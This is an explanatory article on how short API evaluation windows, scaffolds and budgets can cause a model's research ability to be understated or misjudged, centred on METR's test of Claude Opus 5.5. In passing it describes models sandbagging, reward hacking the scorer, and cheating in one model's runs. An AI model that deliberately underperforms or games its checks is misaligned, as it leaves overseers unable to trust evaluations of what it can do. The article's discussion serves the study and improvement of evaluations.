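# Why a ten-day API test may understate or misjudge an AI model's research ability

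## What does it mean to elicit a model's research ability?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a round of tests on an AI model before its developer releases it. Developers run these tests themselves, and so do some government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and a few non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in Berkeley, California. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and the tokens (small units of text that a model reads and writes) to run them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023, twelve of them in partnership with a developer. The latest, from September 2026, is on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

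Outside tests give the public evidence beyond the developer's word. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes them as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about critical safety capabilities. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* makes a more modest claim, that an independent evaluation offers a snapshot of a system and that the science is too new for anyone to certify a system as safe based on one evaluation.

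Evaluators test AI models for many dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also test for the ability to do AI research, which is dangerous less directly. A model that can do the work of AI researchers can help build its successor, which may be better at the same work. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rate of AI progress matters for safety because it "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed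 the threshold.

What a model can do and how much AI speeds up research inside a company are separate questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of investigation, addresses the second. Its main figure, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. (Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.) But according to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A company can therefore speed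 up its research considerably with models that would fail a test of independent research. A model could also do well on such a test without speeding up research much, if the company lacked the computing power to run the experiments the model proposed.

### One task and its parts

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to speed up a training program, the code that turns a body of data into a new AI model. The program takes ten minutes on a given machine, and an attempt succeeds if it cuts the time to below nine minutes without making the trained model worse. This invented example resembles the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two, in 82 recorded steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR (2026) treats such contests as useful evidence because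 the task resembles real AI research and because AI contributions can be compared with years of human progress.

The evaluator seldom has a copy of the model. Access is usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets the evaluator's software send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's reply. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the access they give evaluators varies. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw chain of thought (the text it writes while reasoning), and a setup guide. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it gave outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. If our evaluator has only an early checkpoint,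 the score applies only to that checkpoint, and the model may score higher or lower after more training.

On its own, the model can only suggest better code. To act on the suggestion it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, retries and a control loop. Here the scaffold sends the model the training program and the instructions. The model replies with a command, such as to change one line and start a timed run. The scaffold executes the command and returns the output, which the model reads before issuing the next command. This repeats until the model submits a final version or its allowance runs out. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. Small differences in the loop can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that a scaffold that keeps a record of progress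 and retries failed steps may let a model finish a long task that the same model never finishes with a simpler scaffold.

An attempt's budget is the amount of tokens, money, computing time and clock time it is allowed. Its size is partly a matter of judgement. In a protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) advised spending at least twice as much on the model as the human labour for the same task would cost. METR (2026) very roughly estimated that each further 1% improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun costs $2,500 in human labour, so the rule would call for at least about $5,000 on a task of that size. The budget is distinct from the evaluation window, which is the period when the evaluator has access to the model. A ten-day window can hold hundreds of short attempts run in parallel, or a few that each take most of a week.

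METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. If a skilled engineer would need eight hours to get the program under nine minutes, that is an eight-hour task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Evaluators estimate it from many tasks of different lengths. Agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they can do, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for eight hours.

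### Drawing the ability out

Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give on a task, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, budget or further training. In its guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) gave several reasons to do this rather than test the model as it comes. Once a model is in wide use, many people will try many ways of getting more out of it. Someone who steals a copy, or an employee of the developer, can retrain it. A developer could also, in principle, adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the ability those tasks are meant to measure, which is harder to get away with if the evaluator is actively trying to make the model succeed.

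Much of the work is reading failed attempts and deciding what went wrong. If the agent submits its first version of the training program without timing it and with most of its budget unspent, METR's guidelines class the failure as spurious. This means it comes from a fixable fault in the setup, since a reminder in the scaffold would fix it on almost any task. If the agent misunderstands a tricky technical point about how the program learns, and no remedy is apparent, the failure counts as real. Some failures fall in between. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less would help on this program and hurt on another.

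Under METR's guidelines, the evaluator tries to fix both spurious and real failures on a set of practice tasks, then runs the final test on different tasks. During the final test, the evaluator may still fix spurious failures but must leave any remaining real ones uncorrected. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested experimentally whether failures fall into these classes. It acknowledged in the accompanying guide that an evaluator who excuses too many failures as spurious will overestimate the model, and one who misses fixable faults will underestimate it.

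A more basic difficulty is that help can turn into teaching. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that after enough extra training or elaborate prompting, it is no longer clear whether the evaluator has revealed an ability or added a new one. For example, an evaluator who tells the model which part of the training program to replace, and with what, has supplied the research idea and is testing only whether the model can carry it out. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* explicitly varies this kind of help. In each of its 19 tasks, the agent receives the script behind an earlier NanoGPT record and has to reproduce the next improvement, either unaided or with hints that range from pseudocode to a paper-like description. Success with the pseudocode is good evidence that a model can implement an idea, but very little evidence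 that it could have found one. One therefore has to know how much help the claim about the model's ability permits before asking whether an evaluator elicited enough.

### The elicitation gap

A little notation makes this exact. Let e stand for a setup (the prompt, tools, scaffold and any extra training) and b for a budget. S(e, b) is the model's expected score with that setup and budget: the average it would reach over a very large number of attempts, correctly scored. Then:

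claimed ability = the highest S(e, b) over all setups and budgets that the claim allows

reported score = the highest value of S(e, b) + sampling noise + scoring error among the few combinations tried

The elicitation gap is the claimed ability minus the reported score, so its size depends on the claim as well as the model. According to OpenAI's playbook, a claim about capability under strong elicitation calls for the strongest credible setup, while a controlled comparison between models can use one shared setup. If the claim is only that one model beats another in a particular scaffold with a particular budget, better setups are irrelevant to it, though the same score could be far below the most the model can do.

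Some published results illustrate how S varies. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ran Kimi K3 in two scaffolds on a version of the speedrun in which lower numbers are better. After 24 hours the best results were nearly level, at 3,125 and 3,135. With more time, the first scaffold reached 2,930 and the second 2,974. The extra time mattered more than the scaffold here, although some of the difference between the scaffolds may be luck, since the 153 runs were spread over 18 models.

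Suppose an evaluator can run our training-program test with three invented setups, each on 20 programs of similar difficulty. The model's expected score is 20% with a plain scaffold, 35% with better tools, and 50% with a scaffold that also keeps careful notes on past experiments. The claim allows all three setups, so the claimed ability is 50%, but the evaluator has time to try only two. If the evaluator leaves out the third, which is likelier when the best scaffold also takes longest to build, the highest expected score found is 35%, which is 15 percentage points below the claimed ability.

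Leaving out a setup can never raise the highest expected score found, because the best score in a set is at least as high as the best score in any part of it. More attempts with the same setups do not correct the underestimate. Twenty attempts at an expected 35% leave a wide margin of error. Two thousand would narrow the 95% confidence interval to roughly 33% to 37%, but the true answer of 50% would lie well outside it, because the interval reflects only chance variation within the setups tried and not the effect of a setup that nobody built.

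For the same reason, a low score is weak evidence that an ability is absent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has elicited a capability optimally. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators only to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and it acknowledges that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that brings large gains within a week.

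Noise can raise the reported score as well as lower it. In the example, if each of the 20 attempts with the second setup has an independent 35% chance of success, the evaluator has about a one in eight chance of seeing ten or more successes and reporting at least 50%, even without trying the best setup. Picking the best of several results makes an inflated score more likely. With two setups that both have an expected score of 35%, the chance that at least one shows 50% or more is nearly one in four. Repeating the winning setup on fresh attempts, and reporting only those, removes the bias from picking the best result. The Decoder reports that METR had this problem with noise on the real speedrun, where careful checking showed that the apparent gains of two of the six models it tried, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were random noise.

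Scoring errors can also make the result too low or too high. A faulty scorer may reject a program that is faster, or accept one that is faster only because it trains a worse model. The model can also distort its score by reward hacking (exploiting the task or its scorer instead of doing the intended work) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Suppose the second setup yields seven true successes in 20 attempts and the scorer wrongly passes five more. The evaluator then reports 60%, ten points above the model's true success rate with the best of the three setups. With correct scoring, and after allowing for noise, the seven successes would have supported a lower bound, a result showing that the model can do at least this well. The 60% can't support a lower bound because it overstates what the model can do, even though the evaluator never tried the best setup.

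## What did METR test in ten business days, and what did it conclude?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation the same day and called the work preliminary. METR had set out to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The second question is largely about other models, since Anthropic could not use Opus 5.5 before training it.

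METR had 10 business days of API access for its capability tests, under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. The same text appears in the model's system card, where a developer reports how it tested a new model and what risks it found. METR's sign-off makes it responsible for the wording, but readers who have only the final version cannot compare it with the draft.

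METR did not intend the evaluation to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies. The summary also did not assess the model's alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends). A low score could therefore reflect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, rather than a lack of ability.

### The tasks

METR based its assessment mainly on how well Opus 5.5 handles long, difficult tasks. It used five tasks in the API tests, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which sample very different parts of research.

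Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a version of the public speedrun that, as its name suggests, limits what the agent may spend. The task and the hardware stay the same, so a contestant has to think of changes to the training approach, code them and time them. The Decoder reports a 33-fold speedup for the public contest, which works out to an average of about 4% for each recorded step.

Noise can easily hide or imitate a gain of that size. A careful contestant therefore repeats promising runs and, when resources are limited, has to choose which ideas to test repeatedly. So the task tests experimental work on a known program, where someone else has set the goal and success is measured by time. An agent could do very well at it without being able to choose a research problem worth solving.

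LMCA is a dataset for testing conceptual reasoning, which researchers need when no affordable experiment can settle a question. For example, a colleague might argue that a change which speeds up the training of a small model will do the same for a model a thousand times larger. Testing this directly could cost millions of dollars, so someone first has to judge whether the argument is sound, and especially whether the benefit is likely to shrink as the model grows. An AI model that judged such arguments well could save a company many failed experiments.

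Scoring this kind of judgement is harder than timing a program. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* introduces the dataset, whose ratings the evaluator can compare with the model's judgement. A high score shows that the model agrees with the ratings, so how informative it is depends on how good the ratings are.

### What METR found

Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found Opus 5.5 better than Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, but considered the gains moderate and not a discontinuous jump. On long tasks, METR also saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

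The choice of Fable 5.1 for comparison matters because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls Opus 5.5 a major step up from its direct predecessor, Opus 5, but puts it at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. If Anthropic's researchers already had Fable 5.1, the extra help they get from Opus 5.5 should be measured against Fable 5.1, not Opus 5.

But a moderate gain over Fable 5.1 is little evidence of how fast research goes with either model. If Fable 5.1 had already doubled the pace of research at Anthropic compared with having no AI, Opus 5.5 would at least double it as well, even though METR would see no sudden jump between the models. "Moderate gains" therefore implies "no dramatic acceleration" only if the earlier model was not already accelerating research dramatically.

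The weaknesses on long tasks contrast with what early customers reported, but those reports are testimonials in a product launch and probably show the model at its best. One customer completed a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, which Anthropic says would have taken an engineering team weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), a developer at the software company Clio let the model work unattended overnight and told Anthropic that it stayed on task for over 18 hours. Migrating code is also unlike much of research, where people often have to decide halfway through whether the original idea was any good. In a migration, the engineers know what the finished program should do and can check whether it does it.

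Some of the weaknesses may also have been spurious failures. For example, an agent that builds two days of work on one lucky timing result might only have needed a reminder to repeat surprising results. Finding such fixes takes time, and the difficulty is not specific to Opus 5.5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

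METR's doubt about full automation is easier to accept, since an agent that makes avoidable mistakes on long tasks is poorly suited to running a research programme alone. But those mistakes don't settle whether it could dramatically accelerate research, which is much less demanding.

### Anthropic's own finding

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the model's AI research abilities as equal to or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model. It describes Opus 5.5 as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic also reports that its internal measures of the pace of research "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

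A 2× acceleration means making a year's progress in six months. It has to be sustained, so one unusually good month would not count. It also has to be attributable to AI, so a company that doubled its pace mainly by buying more computing power would not meet the standard. Research at Anthropic could therefore have sped up a great deal without contradicting the finding. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites an estimate from the same card of at least a 1.5-fold speedup, which is large but compatible with a true figure below two.

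Anthropic adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". An organisation called Frontier Design also evaluated the model before release. METR's findings are evidence that Opus 5.5 is far from substituting for researchers, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2× figure. One would expect moderate gains and avoidable mistakes if AI had sped up Anthropic's research by half, but one could also see them if AI had doubled its speed.

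### Which conclusions can the API tests support?

Tests through an API can directly support METR's conclusions that Opus 5.5 is moderately better than Fable 5.1, has weaknesses on long tasks, and probably can't automate AI research. They are also relevant to whether using the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, but that depends too on how the company's researchers would use it and what else slows them down. You need evidence from inside the company to know whether research had already accelerated, such as records of how quickly its models improved and how much computing power went into them. Anthropic based its own finding about the pace of research on internal measures of this kind.

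The API tests provide indirect evidence about whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research. If Opus 5.5 is at least as capable as every model Anthropic used while developing it, and Opus 5.5 could not dramatically accelerate research, then the earlier models presumably had not done so either. This argument fails if Anthropic was using a stronger unreleased model, which an outside evaluator with access only to Opus 5.5 cannot check. METR did see results from unreleased models in its eleven-week assessment at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

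## How long do outside evaluators get, and where do the days go?

METR's ten business days with Opus 5.5 were a fairly long window by recent standards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists the testing lengths that developers and evaluators have made public. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so anyone relying on a figure should check it in the document the list quotes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR's summary gives the one for Opus 5.5.

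| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Documented window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days of API access | METR |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit | 8 days | miclchen, quoting the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen, citing the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | One week | miclchen, quoting the system card |
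| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen, quoting the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of testing by human experts | miclchen, quoting the system card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen, quoting METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
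| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen, quoting METR's report |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | miclchen, quoting the system card and METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen, quoting the system card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | miclchen, quoting METR's report |
| *History:* o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen, quoting METR's report |
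| *History:* GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About two and a half months before launch (miclchen's inference) | miclchen, from dates in the system card |
| *History:* Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several outside groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen, quoting the technical report |
| *History:* GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Length not stated; recruitment began about seven months before launch | miclchen, from the system card |

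These rows cover only models for which someone published a length, and undisclosed windows may have been longer or shorter. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR described the kinds of access it had but not the number of days. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* mentions only a "limited time window" in March 2026 for METR's test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

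Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table supports this only in part. The AI Security Institute's time fell from eight days with Opus 4.5 to three working days with Opus 4.6, but METR's has not fallen steadily. METR had a week with GPT-4.5, three weeks with GPT-5, and two weeks each with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 5.5.

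The units also differ. SecureBio's eight days were calendar days, from 2 to 9 April, and included only six weekdays. For o3, the system card lists 15 days and METR reports three weeks, which match if the 15 are working days.

Outside evaluators may spend less time testing a model than they have access to it. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and the model was released on 7 August. According to miclchen, METR's work took three of those four weeks, and it is unclear from public information whether its access lasted until the release. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and another two days later, but it had less time to test than those dates suggest and gave no formal assessment.

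The number of staff matters too. Ten people working for three days put in as many person-days as two people working for fifteen, but only the two-person team has enough time to watch an attempt that lasts a week.

### From the first connection to the published text

An evaluator first has to connect its software to the developer's API. The developer may still be changing the servers that run an unreleased model, so the evaluator checks that replies arrive reliably and fast enough for attempts that last many hours. The evaluator then does trial runs on practice tasks, and these runs often fail for mundane technical reasons. For example, the scaffold may treat a late reply as the agent giving up.

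The staff read these failed attempts, decide which failures are spurious, and change the scaffold to prevent them. They then need another trial, since a fix can introduce a new fault. For instance, if the scaffold now waits longer for each reply, a broken connection may use up hours of the agent's clock time before anyone notices.

The full runs come next, and someone has to read those transcripts too. METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, so it could not simply use the scoring program's scores. Longer attempts also take longer to read, although evaluators can use other AI models to pick out suspicious passages.

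Finally, the evaluator writes up the results and clears the text with the developer. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it had an informal understanding that the teams were checking for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review.

Clearing a report for publication can take much longer than the work it describes. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks at OpenAI reviewing the system that monitors the company's agents. They finished on 11 August 2026, but their public summary didn't appear until 22 October, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Some of those ten weeks presumably went to writing a 61-page internal report and giving OpenAI time to fix the flaws they had found.

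Evaluators can do part of this work before they have the model. The AI Security Institute designs its experiments, has them reviewed, and drafts the report of results before connecting to a new model. But staff can only tune the final prompts and settings once they see how the model behaves, so most of the elicitation still has to happen inside the window.

### An illustrative calendar

The following calendar is invented and does not describe how METR spent its time with Opus 5.5. Suppose an evaluator has ten working days, starting on a Wednesday. It connects to the model and starts trial runs on the first day, looks for spurious failures on the second, and changes and retests the scaffold on the third. The full runs go from Monday to Thursday of the following week. Staff read transcripts on Friday, then spend the last two days writing the report and clearing it with the developer.

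Setup, review and writing have taken six of the ten days, which leaves four for full runs. That is enough for eight twelve-hour attempts in a row if the agent works through the night, but not for a six-day attempt. If the window had opened on a Monday, the four days would have fallen on either side of a weekend, and one six-day attempt could just have fitted if the API stayed open, with no time to repeat it. An evaluator that writes its report after its access ends would gain two more days for runs, if the release date allows it.

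Some research attempts last six days or more. On Prime Intellect's version of the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents try to reduce the number of training steps, GPT-5.6 Sol's best result came from a 6.1-day run. Claude Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours and got down to 2,726 in an 8.7-day run. An evaluator with four days for full runs would have had to stop Fable 5 less than halfway through.

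*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Opus 4.7, worked on the same problem for two weeks. They trained about 10,000 small models and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, equivalent to about 42 chips running around the clock. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 training steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. Repeating this experiment would take roughly all of an evaluator's ten-business-day window, leaving no time to set it up or read the results.

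An evaluator can get more attempts by running them in parallel. With 20 at a time, the four days hold 160 twelve-hour attempts instead of eight, which greatly reduces sampling noise. The evaluator can also try several setups side by side. What it cannot get this way is more chances to learn from one batch of failures before starting the next. If T is the time available for full runs, L the length of an attempt, and R the time needed to read the results and fix the setup between rounds, then:

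number of rounds = (T + R) / (L + R), rounded down

In 96 hours, evaluators can run eight rounds of twelve-hour attempts if they don't pause between rounds. If the staff take twelve hours after each round to read the results and make changes, they can run four. With the same pause, they can run only one round of 48-hour attempts. The number of parallel attempts does not appear in the formula because running more attempts at once does not change how long a round takes.

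Rounds matter because one fault can hide another. Suppose the agent in our training-program task crashes while loading the data. After the evaluator fixes that, the agent loses its notes after five hours, and after the second fix, it stops with half its budget unused. A hundred parallel attempts would all crash at the first fault and reveal nothing about the other two. The evaluator needs three rounds to find all three faults and a fourth to get a score unaffected by them.

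As models improve, evaluators can also fit fewer rounds of testing and fixes into the same window. If a model can only do useful work for an hour, they can go through many rounds in a few days, but a model that keeps making progress for a week needs week-long attempts to show what it can do. If windows stay the same length, evaluators will have to either cut attempts short or test better models with fewer fixes, and both make an underestimate more likely.

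API limits can also reduce the number of parallel attempts. Axios reports that researchers often share one access point with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. If the cap allows only five attempts at a time, the 160 attempts in the example fall to 40.

### How much time is enough?

Two documents from 2025 give a figure of 20 business days, about four weeks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as quoted by miclchen, calls a period of at least that length "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, says at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for the various stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems".

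The Code and AEF-1 both allow exceptions: the Code says "most", and AEF-1 says "often" and limits the claim to novel systems. Charnock and colleagues at one point describe the Code as requiring 20 days for most evaluations, which is stronger than the wording miclchen quotes. A developer could argue that Opus 5.5 was not substantially novel because METR found only moderate gains over Fable 5.1, but METR learned this by testing the model. When the developer and evaluator agree on a testing window, the evaluator may have little more than the developer's word on how novel the model is.

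Among the 2025 and 2026 entries in the table, only GPT-5's access period could have reached 20 business days. If METR kept access until the day before the model's release, it had exactly 20, counting from 10 July. METR had half as long with Opus 5.5.

Doubling the window can more than double the time for full runs. If setup, review and writing still take six days, as in the illustrative calendar, a 20-day window leaves 14 days for runs instead of four. A careful evaluator would spend some of the extra days on better elicitation. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, build scaffolds suited to the model or rerun tests that failed. They rely on evaluators' reports and earlier research, not on an experiment that gave evaluators different amounts of time with the same model, so we can't tell from their work how much a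 score would rise with ten more days.

The AI Security Institute ties the time it needs to what it finds. In a plan it wrote before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it described three levels of testing:

- Light testing is automated. It takes a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting.
- Standard testing adds elicitation by hand and some work by outside experts. It takes one to two weeks.
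- Elevated testing can include full expert testing and studies of how much the model helps people. It can take several weeks.

A worrying or surprising result at one level triggers testing at the next. The institute called the plan a work in progress and said it was unclear how well results at one level predict those at a higher one. If light testing misses an ability, the result will not look surprising, so it will not trigger the longer tests that might have found the ability.

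By this measure, three working days with Opus 4.6 were enough for light testing but not for the checks and reporting that go with it, unless the institute's tests have since become faster. Ten business days would be enough for standard testing but would leave little time for any follow-up tests.

### Why are the windows short?

Release dates are the most obvious reason evaluations are short. A developer that waits four weeks for an evaluator delays its income from a finished model, and a competitor may release a better one in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer's staff have to support the evaluation, which is a greater burden the longer it lasts. They suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use standard terms, so that less time is spent negotiating.

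The final checkpoint may also be ready only shortly before release. If the developer is still training the model four weeks before launch, an evaluator who starts then will be testing a different model from the one the public gets. Even a cooperative developer would have to postpone the launch to allow a long test of the final model.

Developers also fear that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA. This seems a better reason to limit what evaluators can see than to limit how long they can test. An evaluator who only sends text to an API learns little about how the developer built the model, and information about an unreleased model's abilities could leak even during a short test.

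Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows and limited API access result from evaluators' dependence on AI companies. Companies give access to their unreleased models voluntarily, he said, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". This would explain why an evaluator that wants 20 days accepts three, since refusing might leave it with none.

Evaluators could start earlier, on a checkpoint from before the end of training. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, but it said researchers still had to work out how similar a proxy must be to the released model and how to check the results. Even if scores from an early checkpoint do not carry over, much of the setup might. In the illustrative calendar, an evaluator who had already connected to the API and fixed the scaffold would gain up to three days for full runs,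 which would make room for a six-day attempt. The evaluator would still need a short trial with the final checkpoint, because a fix that helps one version may not help another.

Safety is another reason to start earlier. In a post that Axios quotes, Apollo's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. A company can also use a model to speed up its own AI research as soon as the model is good enough, which may be weeks or months before release. A test timed for the launch may therefore come after some of the acceleration it is meant to warn of.

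Longer-term access would make it easier for evaluators to start early. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave the six company laptops, office space and internal tools. With continuing access, they should not have to set up each evaluation from scratch before a launch. METR's eleven-week assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic suggests that more time and detail can change evaluators' conclusions. In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR wrote that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks to AI progress "changed several times as we received more detailed information".

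Evaluators can also continue testing after release, when they no longer need the developer's invitation. Kinniment and colleagues published their evaluations of public models two months after Opus 5.5 came out. Later tests can use scaffolds that did not exist at launch, and the AI Security Institute lists new agent frameworks among the reasons to test a model again. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the public version may have safeguards and usage limits that hide part of its ability. The results also come too late to affect the decision to release the model, though they can still affect how the company uses it in its own research, which continues after the launch.

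## How much do the scaffold, the tools and the budget change the score?

A model by itself keeps no memory between requests. Before each step, the scaffold has to send it the instructions, the commands so far, their output and any notes. All of this has to fit into the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. An agent that has worked on our training program for two days will have produced far more text than that, so the scaffold has to leave something out.

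The simplest way to keep a long run within the model's context window is to drop the oldest messages, but the agent may then spend hours retesting a change that failed on the first morning. Compaction avoids this by replacing the earlier messages with a summary, as long as the summary includes the results that matter later.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tests two scaffold settings on a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The benchmark's official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again before each move from only a partial list of past moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score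 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, and these figures do not separate the effects of the two settings.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later saw a similar jump in its own tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, its best result with that harness, and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Its best score with the Provider Adapter was 99.9%, at a different reasoning setting.

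The Standard harness cost more to run, about $26,000 compared with $19,000, so a smaller budget does not explain its lower score. The 37-point gap shows how much a scaffold can lower a model's score just by handling memory badly. However, ARC-AGI-3 is not a research test. Its games have fixed rules and a definite goal, so the gap is weak evidence of how much an agent doing research would gain from better memory.

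Results are mixed on longer, more technical work. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks from advanced mathematics. In each task, an agent must rewrite an informal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 79 tasks before its first compaction and 180 by the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 176 to 201. GPT-6 Astra solved 281, all before it needed any compaction.

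Compaction helps only if an attempt exceeds the context window, which depends on the model and the task. An evaluator who saw no benefit from compaction for Astra on these proofs could still need it for a week of experiments.

### Tools, checks and retries

Tools let an agent test its ideas. AutoformBench has 230 tasks with a single proof to complete. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of them when it had to answer in one reply without tools, and 163 when it could use tools and revise its work.

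To find out which tools mattered, Arnal and colleagues removed them one at a time on 72 of the tasks. These are the numbers that GPT-5.6 Sol solved:

| Tools available | Tasks solved, of 72 |
|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 43, 44, 43 |
| No search of the Lean library | 44 |
| No interactive checker | 45 |
| No full build of the project | 39 |
| Neither the checker nor the build | 4 |
| Files only | 1 |

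The interactive checker and the full build both let the agent run its proof and read the error messages. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well with one of them as with both, but with neither it could not find its mistakes and its score collapsed. Losing only the build hurt Gemini 3.7 Flash more. It solved 36 to 38 tasks with all tools but only 24 without the build.

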